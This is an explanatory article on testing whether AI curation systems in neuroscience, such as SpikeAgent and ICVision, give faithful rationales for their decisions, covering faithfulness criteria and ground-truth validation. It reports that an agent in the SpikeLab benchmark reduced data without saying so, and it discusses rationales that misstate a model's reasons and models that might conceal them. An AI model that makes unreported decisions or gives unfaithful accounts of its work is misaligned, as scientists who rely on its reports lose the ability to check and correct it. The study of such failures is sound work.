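# Checking the explanations that AI systems give for scientific data-analysis decisions

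## Automated analysis decisions and the explanations that come with them

Data curation is the stage of a scientific study when someone decides which data go into the analysis and how to label them. For example, a neuroscientist might discard a signal that looks like electrical interference, or a database editor might merge two entries that describe the same compound. Each choice to keep, reject, merge or label an item is a curation decision.

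Researchers have long made data-analysis decisions by eye or with short programs. Some laboratories now hand them to AI systems built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Such a system returns each decision with a rationale, a few sentences giving a reason for it. Many of these systems are agents, in which the language model can also plan a series of steps, run code and read the results. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 45 agents for data analysis and treated interpretation and explanation as one of six stages of the work. It found that more than 90% of the agents had no explicit mechanism for trust and safety, a category that includes whether anyone can audit the output.

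### Spike sorting

Neurons signal to one another with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. An electrode in the brain picks up the spikes of many neurons at once, on top of background noise. Spike sorting separates the spikes from the noise and assigns each one to a neuron. In *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data*, Buccino, Sridhar and colleagues attribute the difficulty of spike sorting to the fading of a spike's amplitude over tens of micrometres and the dense packing of neurons. As a result, only a cell right beside the electrode is easy to tell from its neighbours.

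Spike-sorting software filters the voltage trace, detects apparent spikes, and groups those with similar shapes into clusters called units. Ideally a unit contains the spikes of one neuron, but it can also contain spikes from several neurons, or interference that recurs with the same shape. Someone therefore has to judge whether each unit is good or noise, mostly from its waveform, signal-to-noise ratio and inter-spike intervals.

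The waveform is the curve of voltage against time, averaged over the unit's spikes. A good waveform has a distinct peak with a quiet baseline on either side, and individual spikes follow it closely.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) puts a number on how far that peak stands out. SpikeInterface's *Signal-to-noise ratio (snr)*, a page in the documentation of a widely used open-source package for spike data, defines it as

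SNR = A / σ

where A is the maximum amplitude of the mean waveform on the channel that records it best, and σ is the standard deviation of the background noise on that channel. A unit that peaks at 60 microvolts over noise of 12 microvolts has an SNR of 5. A high value suggests a real neuron and a value near zero suggests heavy contamination, though neither settles the matter.

Inter-spike intervals (ISIs) are the gaps between consecutive spikes of a unit. A neuron that has just fired cannot fire again for a short time, called its refractory period, which spike sorters often take to be about 1.5 milliseconds. If a unit contains two spikes one millisecond apart, they did not both come from the same neuron. Analysts plot the intervals as a histogram and look for any shorter than the refractory period, which they call ISI violations.

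SNR and ISI violations both assess contamination, or whether a unit contains things it should not. SpikeInterface's *Quality metrics* distinguishes them from measures of completeness, which assess whether the unit is missing spikes. One such measure, the presence ratio, is the share of the recording during which the software detected the unit at all. A unit can have an excellent SNR and still miss half of its neuron's spikes.

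None of these measures has a natural cut-off. The Allen Institute's *Visualizing Unit Quality Metrics* describes a gradient from nearly complete, clean units to incomplete, contaminated ones, but each analysis must either include or exclude each unit. It recommends that the choice ideally rest on objective metrics that do not bias the end results. This is difficult to achieve. A noise unit that survives curation is treated as a neuron in every later analysis, and two neurons in one unit look like a single cell that responds to both of their preferred stimuli. Wrong rejections can also affect some kinds of neurons more than others. Because amplitude fades with distance, a strict SNR cut removes mostly small and distant neurons. A rule that drops any unit absent for over a fifth of the recording will also drop a neuron that fires only during one part of the experiment.

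Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, where blinks and muscle tension can obscure it. Analysts split the recording mathematically into components, label each one as brain activity or as an artefact such as a blink, and rebuild the signal without the artefacts. *AutocleanEEG ICVision* (ElSayed, Westerkamp and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that does the labelling. In one recording, an older classifier, ICLabel, labelled a component from the front of the head as eye movement and removed it, while ICVision labelled it as brain activity and kept it. The signal cleaned with ICVision had a clear peak at 8.2 hertz, in the range of the brain's alpha rhythm, and the signal cleaned with ICLabel did not. That one label would therefore change any later measurement of alpha activity in the recording. ElSayed and colleagues count the case as a success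 for their system, but they give no independent evidence of what the component was.

Nobody can look closely at every such decision any more. Buccino and colleagues, who run a sorting pipeline at the Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics, describe a two-hour session with six probes that yielded 4,563 units. At half a minute per unit, one person would need about 38 hours to judge them. By August 2025 the pipeline had processed 1,287 sessions. One automatic labelling method classed over a million of the resulting units as neural, while a set of fixed thresholds passed just over 700,000. The two methods use slightly different criteria, since the larger count includes units that mix several neurons, but the gap gives an idea of how many units would be kept under one method and rejected under the other. Buccino and colleagues still provide an interface for manual curation, and they mention tools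 that use language models as a possible source of guidance.

### Vision-language models and chain of thought

The tool they cite for this is SpikeAgent, and it depends on two pieces of technology that need a short explanation.

A language model writes its answer in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. Each piece depends on the user's text, called the prompt, and on what the model has written so far. A vision-language model (VLM) also accepts images. ElSayed and colleagues describe an encoder, which turns the image into arrays of numbers, and a decoder, which writes text from those numbers and the prompt. When a VLM writes that a waveform has a clean baseline, it produces that phrase the same way it produces the rest of its text. The phrase may well be correct, but the model has not measured the image the way a program computes an SNR.

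Chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it gives its answer. A user can prompt it by asking for it or by showing the model a worked example. Each new piece of text depends on the earlier ones, so the reasoning can affect the answer, and it improves the answer on many problems with several steps. Because people can read the reasoning, developers of analysis systems often offer it as an explanation. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reports what determined the answer, which it may not do.

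### SpikeAgent

*Spike sorting AI agent* (Lin, Marin-Llobet and colleagues, preprint, February 2025) describes a system that takes a request in plain English and carries out all of spike sorting, from loading the recording to producing the final report. For most steps, a language model writes and runs code, with established sorting algorithms grouping the spikes. But in the curation step, a vision-language model (VLM) judges each unit.

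The process starts with a prompt that describes the task and lists the features of a high-quality unit, such as amplitude, peak clarity, noise level and how consistent the waveform is from spike to spike. The prompt also gives scoring instructions and includes pictures of units already labelled good or noisy, so that the model can compare the new unit with them. This technique, called few-shot learning, adapts the model to a task through the prompt, without retraining.

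The model then receives the unit itself, which in the simplest set-up is only a picture of the average waveform, three milliseconds wide. Lin and colleagues also tried adding the ISI histogram, with the 1.5-millisecond refractory period marked, and in a further version the SNR and ISI figures as text. Another version used ordinary code to remove units with poor figures before they reached the model.

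Several VLM "reviewers", each an independent run of a model on the same material, then judge the unit. The speed tests used three per unit. Each reviewer returns a written reason, a score from 0 to 1 and a label, Good or Noise, and a voting step combines these outputs into the final decision. Lin and colleagues suggest that users recheck units with middling scores, such as 0.5 to 0.7, because the system often labels them as noise although they may be real. They set the models' temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is, to 0.7. At that setting, the same model can give a different reason for the same unit on a second run, and sometimes a different label.

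In the published samples of these reasons, one reviewer wrote that a unit's SNR of 3.71 was "lower than the ideal range", which it put at 4.5 to 5.0, and that the unit's shape was clear but its peak less pronounced than in the examples. The human experts also considered this unit noise. A reviewer called another unit's SNR of 5.69 excellent and its baseline very clean.

A trained curator would mention these sorts of things, and the SNR figure is easy to check. But the figure was in the prompt, so repeating it in the reason shows that the model can copy a number and compare it with a range, not that the comparison produced the label. The reviewer also mentioned the weak peak, which might have been enough on its own. Lin and colleagues also report that decisions shift with the wording of the prompt, for instance when it tells the model to act as a "strict" or "generous" reviewer. That one word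 could decide the outcome for a borderline unit, and none of the sample reasons mentions it.

In their abstract, Lin and colleagues claim that the system's reports provide "transparent justifications" for each sorting decision. They tested the decisions by comparing the labels with a consensus of human experts, and found agreement on 86.8% and 90.8% of units in the two configurations they discuss most closely. They also measured speed and how consistently the models and the experts agreed among themselves. They used a language model as a judge only to determine how far along the pipeline each agent got before it failed. For the justifications, they present selected examples alongside expert opinion. They do not report a test of faithfulness, such as changing the SNR in the prompt to see whether the label changes accordingly.

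The system labelled as noise a unit that a human expert had judged to be a spike. Lin and colleagues attribute this to insufficient inter-spike interval (ISI) information and to discrepancies the model found with its examples. A reader can easily miss that this is a causal claim. Supporting it would require running the unit again with better ISI information or other examples, which Lin and colleagues do not report doing.

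The VLMs in these experiments were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Sonnet, all since superseded, so the agreement figures only describe VLMs as of early 2025. The experiments also did not test whether the explanations were faithful, and switching to a newer model would not change that. The system is now a software package, SpikeAgent. Version 1.0.0 includes tutorials in which a VLM labels units good or bad from waveforms, spike locations and plots of spike timing, and separately decides whether two units belong to the same neuron and should be merged. Its documentation still gives the 2025 preprint as the reference.

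### Where an explanation comes from

Two AI systems can give equally fluent reasons for their decisions but produce those reasons in quite different ways. How a system produces an explanation limits what readers could learn from it.

Lin and colleagues describe SpikeAgent's reviewers as writing their reasoning as a chain of thought and giving the score and label with it. If the reasoning comes first, it is part of the input from which the model produces the label, so it could influence the label. It may still have no effect, because the model's processing of the image can already determine a label such as "Noise" before the model writes any reasoning.

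ICVision, by contrast, writes the label before the explanation. The sample output that ElSayed and colleagues print gives a label ("eye"), then a confidence of 0.92, and then an explanation that mentions the signal's frontal location and slow deflections. Because the model has already written the label by then, the explanation cannot have helped to produce it. The model may still have chosen "eye" because of those features, in which case the explanation is right, but the order of writing gives no assurance of that. ElSayed and colleagues nevertheless call the explanation "the reasoning trail" behind the label. They support this by reporting that expert reviewers rated 97% of the explanations they looked at as excellent or acceptable, but those ratings only measure how the text reads to experts.

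An explanation can also come from a model that had no part in the decision. The Allen Institute pipeline, for example, labels units with a random forest, a classifier that combines the outputs of many small decision trees. Suppose a laboratory passed the resulting label and the unit's quality metrics to a language model and asked for a readable explanation. The explanation would probably be sensible, but it would be a guess, because the language model has no access to the trees and can only write what usually justifies such a label. Something similar can happen in larger systems, such as the designs Rahman and colleagues describe, in which separate models collect the data, explore it, build a statistical model and write the report. The model writing the report has to guess the others' reasons unless it receives a full record of what they did.

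Voting complicates the explanation. If one reviewer votes Noise because a unit has a low SNR, a second votes Noise because its peak has an odd shape, and a third votes Good, the final label is Noise by majority vote. A summary saying that the system rejected the unit for its low SNR and odd peak would describe reasoning that none of the reviewers followed. Printing the three votes and their reasons side by side avoids this but makes the report longer.

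Other decisions follow a fixed rule in a program. In the Allen Institute pipeline, a unit passes the default check if its ISI violation ratio is below 0.5, its amplitude cutoff (an estimate of the share of its spikes that were too small to detect) is below 0.1, and its presence ratio is above 0.8. If a unit has an ISI violation ratio of 0.7 and meets the other two conditions, the sentence "rejected because the ISI violation ratio was 0.7 and the limit is 0.5" fully explains how the program reached its decision. Anyone can rerun the rule and get the same answer. The rule may still be a poor one, and the sentence doesn't explain why someone chose 0.5 as the limit.

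Working systems mix these sources. When SpikeAgent filters with code first, a rule removes some units and a vote among models that write prose removes others, so one report can contain both kinds of reason with no difference in formatting. An agent that writes its own analysis code also makes choices it doesn't explain. The preprint *SpikeLab*, which introduces a more tightly constrained agent for spike data, reports that language models without such constraints make silent methodological errors and unreported decisions. In its benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6, working unassisted, invented methods ad hoc and reduced the data without saying so. A scientist has to read the code to find such choices, because the rationales in the output don't mention them.

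## What a faithful explanation is

Suppose a spike-sorting system labels a unit Noise and gives its low SNR as the reason. A scientist might want to know whether the SNR is low, whether a low SNR justifies rejecting the unit, whether the low SNR produced the label, and whether colleagues will find the reason convincing. People often treat these questions as one because a careful human curator's notes tend to do well on all of them.

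A rationale is factually accurate if its statements about the data are true. Its reasoning is valid if those statements, taken as true, would support the decision by the standards of the field. The rationale is faithful to the extent that it reports what determined the decision, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a reader.

An invented unit shows how an explanation can have some of these properties without the others. The unit's spikes peak at 41 microvolts and the noise is 12 microvolts, so its SNR is 3.4. Its baseline is clean, almost none of its inter-spike intervals are shorter than the refractory period, and it fires only in the last 20 minutes of an hour-long recording. The system labels it Noise. Each row of the table pairs a possible rationale with an assumed cause of the label. In a real system, nobody would know the cause so directly.

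| Rationale | What determined the label | Accurate | Valid | Faithful | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The SNR of 3.4 is low, so the peak barely stands out." | The word "strict" in the prompt | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Many intervals are shorter than the refractory period, so the spikes have several sources." | The low SNR | No | Yes | No | Until someone opens the histogram |
| "The baseline is noisy, so the shape is unreliable." | The model mistook the plot's gridlines for noise | No | Yes | Yes | Until someone looks at the plot |
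| "The unit is silent for 40 minutes, and a real neuron would fire throughout." | The silence | Yes | No | Yes | Only to a newcomer |
| "The prompt called for a strict review." | The word "strict" in the prompt | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A rationale that is true and sensible but unfaithful, like the one about the SNR of 3.4, is hard to catch. A scientist who checks the figure will find it correct and may conclude that the system applies an SNR cut. The paper's methods section might then describe a cut that the system never applied, even though one word in the prompt determined the decision. The example is plausible, since Lin and colleagues saw SpikeAgent's decisions shift between "strict" and "generous" prompts.

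The faithful rationales in the table look worse but are more useful for finding faults. The rationale about the noisy baseline is false, but a reader can use it to trace the mistake to the gridlines and redraw the plot without them. The one about the silence shows a rule that would discard every neuron that responds only to something late in the experiment.

A vision-language model can also read a scientific figure accurately without drawing valid inferences from it. In *A Pathway to General-Purpose Scientific AI*, D'Souza, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe a progression in which a model sees the parts of a figure, reads its values, understands what they represent, reasons from them, and justifies its answer. They cite an evaluation in chemistry and materials science in which models extracted numbers well but did much worse on questions that needed several steps of inference. By justifying,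 they mean locating the relevant evidence, separating observation from interpretation, and expressing uncertainty where the evidence is thin. A model could do all of this after reaching its answer in some other way, so even a good justification of this kind doesn't show that the explanation is faithful.

How much faithfulness matters depends on what the reader wants to do. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) suggest that people treat a model's explanations of its own decisions as arguments to evaluate rather than as accounts of how the model reached them. This works well for a single unit, because a curator who reads about refractory violations can open the histogram and decide, whatever the model based its decision on. It stops working when the curator has 4,000 units and wants to infer from 50 rationales how the system treated the rest, because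 that inference depends on the rationales being faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues seem to recognize this tension, since they also hold that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon".

### Plausibility and human judgement

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about language-processing models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness much of its current form. They define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. As an example of plausibility without faithfulness, they describe systems in which a separate component learns to write explanations from examples that people wrote. The component learns what a good explanation sounds like, but nothing guarantees that its text reflects how the system made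 its decision. In their worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against using human judgement of an explanation's quality to measure its faithfulness. People need the explanation because they cannot see how the model reached its decision, so they have nothing to compare it with. They can only assess whether the reasons seem good, which is plausibility. For the same reason, nobody can assemble a set of correct explanations to score against. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject scoring explanations against the correct answers to the task. A faithful method must explain wrong decisions as well as right ones, and this scoring favours explanations of what the model should have done.

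An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights words in a text. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users trust the answers with nicer-looking highlights and so perform better, although the highlighted words played no part in producing the answer. A spike sorter that happened to write more fluently about easy units would help its users in the same way.

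This argument is strong against judgements that people make by reading a rationale, but people can still check a lot. If a rationale cites an ISI histogram, a person can check the record of the model's inputs. If the model received only the waveform, the histogram did not determine the label, however good the reason sounds. Expert ratings like those for ICVision's explanations aren't based on such a record, though they can be informative about the other three properties.

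Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates the model and loses information, so it will always differ from the model on some inputs. They call instead for degrees of faithfulness, which could differ between tasks or between regions of the input. In spike curation, rationales might be dependable for obvious interference but not for borderline units, and an average over both would hide the difference.

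### Three working criteria

Since nobody can simply read off a model's reasoning, researchers mostly test how its decisions behave.

The counterfactual criterion is that removing the cited reason should change the decision. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) gives a version in which a model that names a set of words as important for its prediction should not be able to make the prediction without them. For the invented unit, a tester would change the SNR in the prompt from 3.4 to 5.5, leave the rest unchanged and run the system again. If the low SNR determined the label, the unit should now pass.

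A unit can have two faults, however, each bad enough for rejection. Correcting only one leaves the label at Noise, so testing them one at a time would make both look irrelevant. The tester has to correct them together as well. It also helps to check the reverse, whether the cited reasons are enough by themselves to produce the label. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a pair of measures for these tests. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's output changes after removing the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest, and sufficiency is how closely those parts alone reproduce the output.

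It can be hard to remove a reason cleanly. The height of the peak is visible in the waveform picture, so a new SNR figure in the text may contradict the image. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a language model can give different answers on identical runs, or change its answer because of a missing comma. One flipped label is therefore weak evidence until the tester has repeated the run and tried some edits that should make no difference. They also note that a model may keep its answer after the evidence is removed, because it relies on what it learned in training. They present this as a weakness of such tests, but concede that it can equally count against the explanation, because the model did not need the evidence that the explanation cited.

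The predictive criterion is that reading the rationale should help someone predict the system's decisions on new inputs. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, want explanations to be general, so that they reveal how the model treats other inputs, and precise, so that what a reader infers matches what the model does. "This doesn't look like a neuron" gives a reader little basis for predicting how the system will classify the next unit. "Units with an SNR below 4.5 are noise" is far more general, but it is imprecise if the system accepts a unit with an SNR of 4.1.

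Readers can often guess the next decision without an explanation, so a fair measurement subtracts what they would have got right anyway. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out a procedure in two phases. A predictor sees the original input, the model's answer and a new input, and predicts the model's answer to the new input. The predictor then repeats the task with the explanation added. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the difference into a score, the normalized simulatability gain:

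NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and A₁ the share with it. If predictors foresee 80% of a sorter's labels unaided and 86% with its rationales, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.3, meaning that the rationales delivered 30% of the possible improvement. A score of zero means no help, and a negative score means that the rationales misled the predictors.

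The choice of new inputs strongly affects what the score measures. Mayne and colleagues used real records that differed from the original in at most two features. With a distant input, the predictor would also need to know how the model treats unrelated things, so the score would no longer measure the explanation alone.

Predicting a model's decisions is a different skill from doing one's own task well, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to user performance largely doesn't apply to the predictive criterion. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, note that one can view the criterion as a special case of faithfulness, though they use it mainly to measure usefulness. However, an unfaithful explanation can meet the criterion when the feature it names is correlated with the one the model uses. In real recordings, a low SNR and a small peak usually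 occur together. If a model judges by the size of the peak in the picture but writes about the SNR, readers who follow the SNR will still predict most of its labels. Showing that the rationale named the wrong feature requires an artificial edit that changes the SNR value but not the picture.

A rationale is complete if it leaves out nothing decisive. Suppose the invented unit would have passed with a higher SNR, and would also have passed under a "generous" prompt. A rationale that cites only the low SNR survives the counterfactual test but omits the prompt, which mattered just as much. Mayne and colleagues found this kind of omission in a moral dilemma. GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the pedestrians' genders were swapped.

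Any word of the prompt might slightly influence a label, so no readable rationale could list every influence. A workable standard is to name whatever would change the label if it were replaced by a realistic alternative, and the scientist has to specify which alternatives are realistic. The rationale should also mention missing evidence. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) counts it as an omission when a report on a patient fails to mention that a test result was unavailable. Similarly, a curator would want to know that a reviewer had no ISI histogram.

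### Self-consistency and internal computation

All these criteria concern a model's inputs and outputs. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests measure self-consistency, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that if a faithful explanation reflects the process behind an answer, a test has to compare the explanation with that process. A tester who only edits inputs and watches outputs never examines it. A model might produce its answers and explanations by separate internal routes that happen to agree, and these routes might not even share parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A favourable verdict on an explanation is also provisional, because the tester may not yet have found the edit that triggers an inconsistency. Parcalabescu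 and Frank compare such testing to a police officer questioning a suspect for hours. They would prefer something like a lie detector, which picks up internal signs that are harder to suppress.

They support the argument by running existing tests on the same 11 open models, all of them now old. The results varied widely between tests. On one set of logic puzzles, a small Llama 2 model counted as faithful in 2% of samples by one test and in over 60% by several others. This evidence is weaker than the argument from the definition, because some tests concern explanations written before the answer and others those written after it, and a model could easily do well on one kind and badly on the other. Still, the disagreement shows that a "faithfulness score" means little unless its authors describe the test they used.

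Parcalabescu and Frank also propose a measure called CC-SHAP, which estimates how much each piece of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of estimates. This comes closer to the model's processing, but they classify it as a measure of self-consistency too. They admit that even examining the model's internals might not show whether an explanation is faithful, because nobody has established how much the processes that produce the answer and the explanation can differ before the explanation becomes unfaithful.

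Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, respond to the objection with a narrower claim that does not cover internal computation. They define behavioural faithfulness as agreement between what a model says its answer depends on and how the model behaves when someone makes the corresponding change. An account that matches what the model does is faithful even if the model does the wrong thing.

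This is enough for many scientific purposes. A neuroscientist who worries that curation has biased a result needs to answer questions about the system's behaviour, such as which neurons it tends to drop and whether it would have kept them if their spikes had been larger. If the rationales lead to the right answers for all the recordings in the study, the result doesn't depend on whether anything inside the model corresponds to "SNR".

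Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanations help people foresee its decisions more than any other sensible text would. They replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which is evidence that they carry some information another model lacks. But the other models' explanations still produced gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own. Most of the benefit therefore came from things another capable model could have written, and only the small remainder supports the case for self-knowledge.

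Parcalabescu and Frank are right that passing a behavioural test does not justify the claim that a model reasoned as its rationale describes. Scientists often don't need that claim, but they do need a statement of the range of inputs the test covered. Agreement on recordings from one kind of probe is evidence about similar recordings, but much weaker evidence about a new probe or another species, where two internal routes that used to give the same answer could give different ones. Mayne and colleagues also caution that their score is an average, which may not be enough assurance when a single bad case would have serious consequences. Anyone who suspects a model of concealing its reasons needs evidence from inside the model, because one that concealed them well enough would pass the behavioural tests.

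### Whose decision the rationale explains

These criteria are easiest to apply when one model both makes the decision and explains it. In a pipeline with several parts, an explanation can be faithful to one part and misleading about another.

Kamalov studied a pipeline of this kind. One model predicts whether a patient with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease, a separate method divides the credit for the prediction among the types of test, and a language model turns the result into prose. When a patient lacked some tests, the pipeline filled in substitutes, and the method gave 12% to 23% of the credit to tests the patient had never had. This could be defended because the substitutes did enter the prediction, but a clinician who reads that a brain scan raised the risk will assume the patient had one. A language model that reports the credit accurately passes the error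 on, so Kamalov scores the credit and the prose separately.

The same problem arises within SpikeAgent's curation step. Lin and colleagues tried two ways of applying limits on SNR and ISI violations. In one, code removed the units that failed the limits before the model judged the rest. In the other, the prompt listed the limits beside each unit's values, and the model weighed them along with the images. Lin and colleagues observed that the written reasoning was less informative with the code filter, because the model had less information to use. They do not report how they measured this.

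The more informative rationales did not come with better decisions. On recordings from a Neuropixels probe, a rigid probe with densely packed recording sites, all four models agreed with the human experts 4.6 to 17.7 percentage points less often with the text version than with the code filter. On recordings from a flexible probe, three models agreed slightly less often and the fourth equally often.

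More informative rationales are not necessarily more faithful. Suppose a model judges units only by waveform shape and ignores the figures. Adding the figures to the prompt still gives it more to write about, so its rationales could become more specific but less faithful. If the model does use the figures, the longer rationales may be both more specific and more faithful. A reader could not tell from the text which case applies.

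The code filter leaves less doubt about what happened, though the written explanation is thinner. The rule fully accounts for the units it rejects. The model never receives the SNR figure for the remaining units, so that figure cannot have affected their labels. But a unit is kept both because it passed the filter and because of its shape, and a complete report would need both reasons, while the model can give only the second. Moving the limit into the prompt lets the model give both, but turns a firm rule into advice that the model may not follow.

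Even with a single model, it can be unclear which decision a rationale explains. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that prompting a model to explain itself can influence its decision. If a laboratory curates a recording without rationales to save money and later requests them for a sample of units, the rationales might explain labels that differ from the original ones.

### When reviewers vote

A decision made by vote may have no single reason. Suppose three reviewers all label the invented unit Noise, one because of its low SNR, one because of what it takes to be an odd peak, and one because of the long silence. Under majority rule, correcting any one of these would change one vote and leave two for Noise, so none of the reasons was decisive by the counterfactual criterion. A summary that kept only the reasons shared by most reviewers would contain no reasons, even though the decision was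 unanimous.

Now suppose the third reviewer votes Good. The low SNR and the odd peak each become decisive, because correcting either would reverse the outcome. The unit and the first two reviewers' reasons are unchanged. Whether a reason decides the outcome can therefore depend on another reviewer's vote, which the reviewer who gave the reason never saw.

Chance plays a part as well. SpikeAgent's reviewers can be separate runs of one model, with some randomness in each. Take a unit that a single run labels Noise 65% of the time. If the runs are independent, the probability that at least two out of three label it Noise is

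3 × 0.65² × 0.35 + 0.65³ ≈ 0.72

so the same unit, with the same data and prompt, would pass more than a quarter of the time. No feature of the unit explains why it failed on one occasion and not another. Its features can only explain why rejection was likely, and a tester would have to measure that over many runs.

Two reviewers voted Noise, one voted Good, and the rule follows the majority. This tally faithfully explains the final label, but not the individual votes. Each reviewer's rationale is a claim about why that reviewer voted as it did, and a tester can check the claim by changing the cited feature and rerunning the reviewer several times.

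## Checking the decision against ground truth or expert labels

A validation should start with the system's decisions, because a good explanation is of little use if the label is wrong. This check is also the simplest to run, since it only requires comparing the system's labels with reference labels for the same items, without reading rationales or looking inside the model. The tester can then sort the items into those the system got right, those it got wrong and those too ambiguous to judge, and use each group in later checks.

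Agreement with a reference does not test the rationales, however. If someone shuffled SpikeAgent's rationales among the units and left the labels alone, its agreement with the experts would not change. A system can also reach correct labels through reasoning that no specialist would accept.

Getting good reference labels is the difficult part. Ground truth is a correct answer that someone knows independently of anyone's judgement, for instance because they added the signal to the data themselves. Where no ground truth exists, researchers usually use expert consensus, which is a label that human reviewers agree on. Reviewers can agree on a wrong label.

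### Recordings with known spikes

The most direct way to get ground truth for spike sorting is to record the same neuron with two electrodes at once. One sits inside the neuron or against its membrane and picks up its spikes unambiguously, while an ordinary probe nearby records the neuron along with its neighbours. These paired recordings are slow and difficult to make, and each one usually gives the true spike times of only one neuron. Buccino and colleagues estimate that the existing datasets cover no more than a few dozen neurons.

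Simulation takes much less work per neuron than paired recording. A program generates the whole recording, so the tester knows every spike in it. *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters* (Magland and colleagues, 2020) describes a public database of 650 recordings with about 35,000 ground-truth units. Nearly all of those units must be simulated, since a paired recording supplies only one. Buccino and colleagues object that simulations often miss the complexities of real data, so a method could do well on them and still perform poorly on real recordings.

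The choice of reference can affect which method looks better. Magland and colleagues found that the sorting program KiloSort2 had a higher average accuracy than its predecessor, KiloSort, especially on paired recordings. In the simulations, however, KiloSort recovered more units with an accuracy above 0.8. The reversal may come partly from switching from an average to a count, but a researcher's choice of program could easily have depended on which result they saw.

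Hybrid recordings are a compromise in which a tester adds artificial spikes to a real recording. Buccino and colleagues built a benchmark this way. Their program picks average spike waveforms at random from a library of earlier recordings and rescales them to a chosen range of amplitudes, such as 50 to 200 microvolts. It then adds the waveforms to the real voltage trace at random times, at an average of 15 per second. Because a probe drifts slightly against the brain tissue, the program also estimates the drift and moves the artificial spikes along with it.

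The program adds only ten artificial neurons at a time, since more would change the character of the recording. It makes five versions of each recording, with a new random set of ten neurons in each version. The 36 recordings from one type of Neuropixels probe gave 1,800 ground-truth units, and the 60 from another type gave 3,000.

The tester then runs a spike sorter on the hybrid recording and looks for the sorted unit that best matches each artificial neuron. A sorted spike counts as a match if it falls within 0.2 milliseconds of a true one. The score is

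accuracy = TP / (TP + FN + FP)

where TP is the number of true spikes the sorter found, FN the number it missed, and FP the number of spikes it wrongly included. Suppose an artificial neuron fires 900 times in a minute, and the sorter finds 810 of those spikes and adds 90 that belong to something else. Its accuracy is 810 / 990, or about 0.82. Its recall (the share of true spikes it found) and its precision (the share of its spikes that are true) are both 0.9.

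The main drawback is computing time. Buccino and colleagues compared two sorters on the first type of probe in about 14 hours by spreading 398 jobs over many machines, and they estimate that a single workstation would have needed 870 hours. They also acknowledge that their artificial neurons are not fully realistic, because the spike times don't follow the rhythms of the surrounding cells and the waveforms don't necessarily come from the same brain region as the recording.

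They also suggest using the benchmark to compare automatic curation methods, although their own two studies compared sorters and levels of data compression. To test a system like SpikeAgent, researchers would run a sorter on a hybrid recording, take the units that match artificial neurons, and count how many the system labels Good. This would measure wrong rejections well but would be much less informative about wrong acceptances, because a unit that matches no artificial neuron could still be a real neuron from the original recording. Measuring wrong acceptances properly requires a full simulation.

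Even when the true spikes are known, someone has to decide what counts as a good unit. In some of their analyses, Buccino and colleagues count a sorted unit as a match if its accuracy is at least 0.2, while the SpikeForest website by default counts only units above 0.8. A unit at 0.5 contains many of a neuron's spikes but misses others or includes false ones, and whether to keep it depends on the analysis.

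### Expert consensus

Most curation systems are tested against expert labels rather than ground truth. Some specialists prefer this. The peer reviewers of *SpikeInterface, a unified framework for spike sorting* agreed that careful manual curation was still the only right way to compare sorting results. Experts can also label the actual recordings a laboratory wants to analyse, including the odd cases that a simulation would leave out.

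Expert labeling takes skilled people's time, and the total grows with the number of people who label each unit. Jain et al. (2025), who presented the curation tool *UnitRefine*, had several experts label each recording. With only one expert, nobody can separate that person's habits from the properties of the data.

Adding experts helps with careless mistakes, because the others usually outvote the one who makes them, but it doesn't help with beliefs they all share. If a whole field regards broad, low spikes as noise, five curators will reject them as reliably as one, and a model that learned from the field's textbooks will probably reject them too. They would all agree, even though the data would be missing a whole class of neurons.

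Some researchers use agreement between spike-sorting programs as a substitute for expert labels. Greene's 2022 student thesis, *Towards Automated Spike Sorting Curation Without Ground Truth Data*, describes evidence that units found by several programs are mostly real. This reference requires only computing time, but it covers few units. In one dataset, other programs confirmed only 2.6% of the 266 units Kilosort2 found. Programs that work in similar ways can also make the same mistake.

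### SpikeAgent's agreement with experts

Lin and colleagues break down SpikeAgent's two agreement figures by label. In the flexible-probe recording, SpikeAgent and the expert consensus both labelled 63.1% of units as noise and 23.7% as real spikes, for a total agreement of 86.8%. In the Neuropixels recording, they agreed on 90.8% of units, with 38.5% labelled as noise and 52.3% as spikes.

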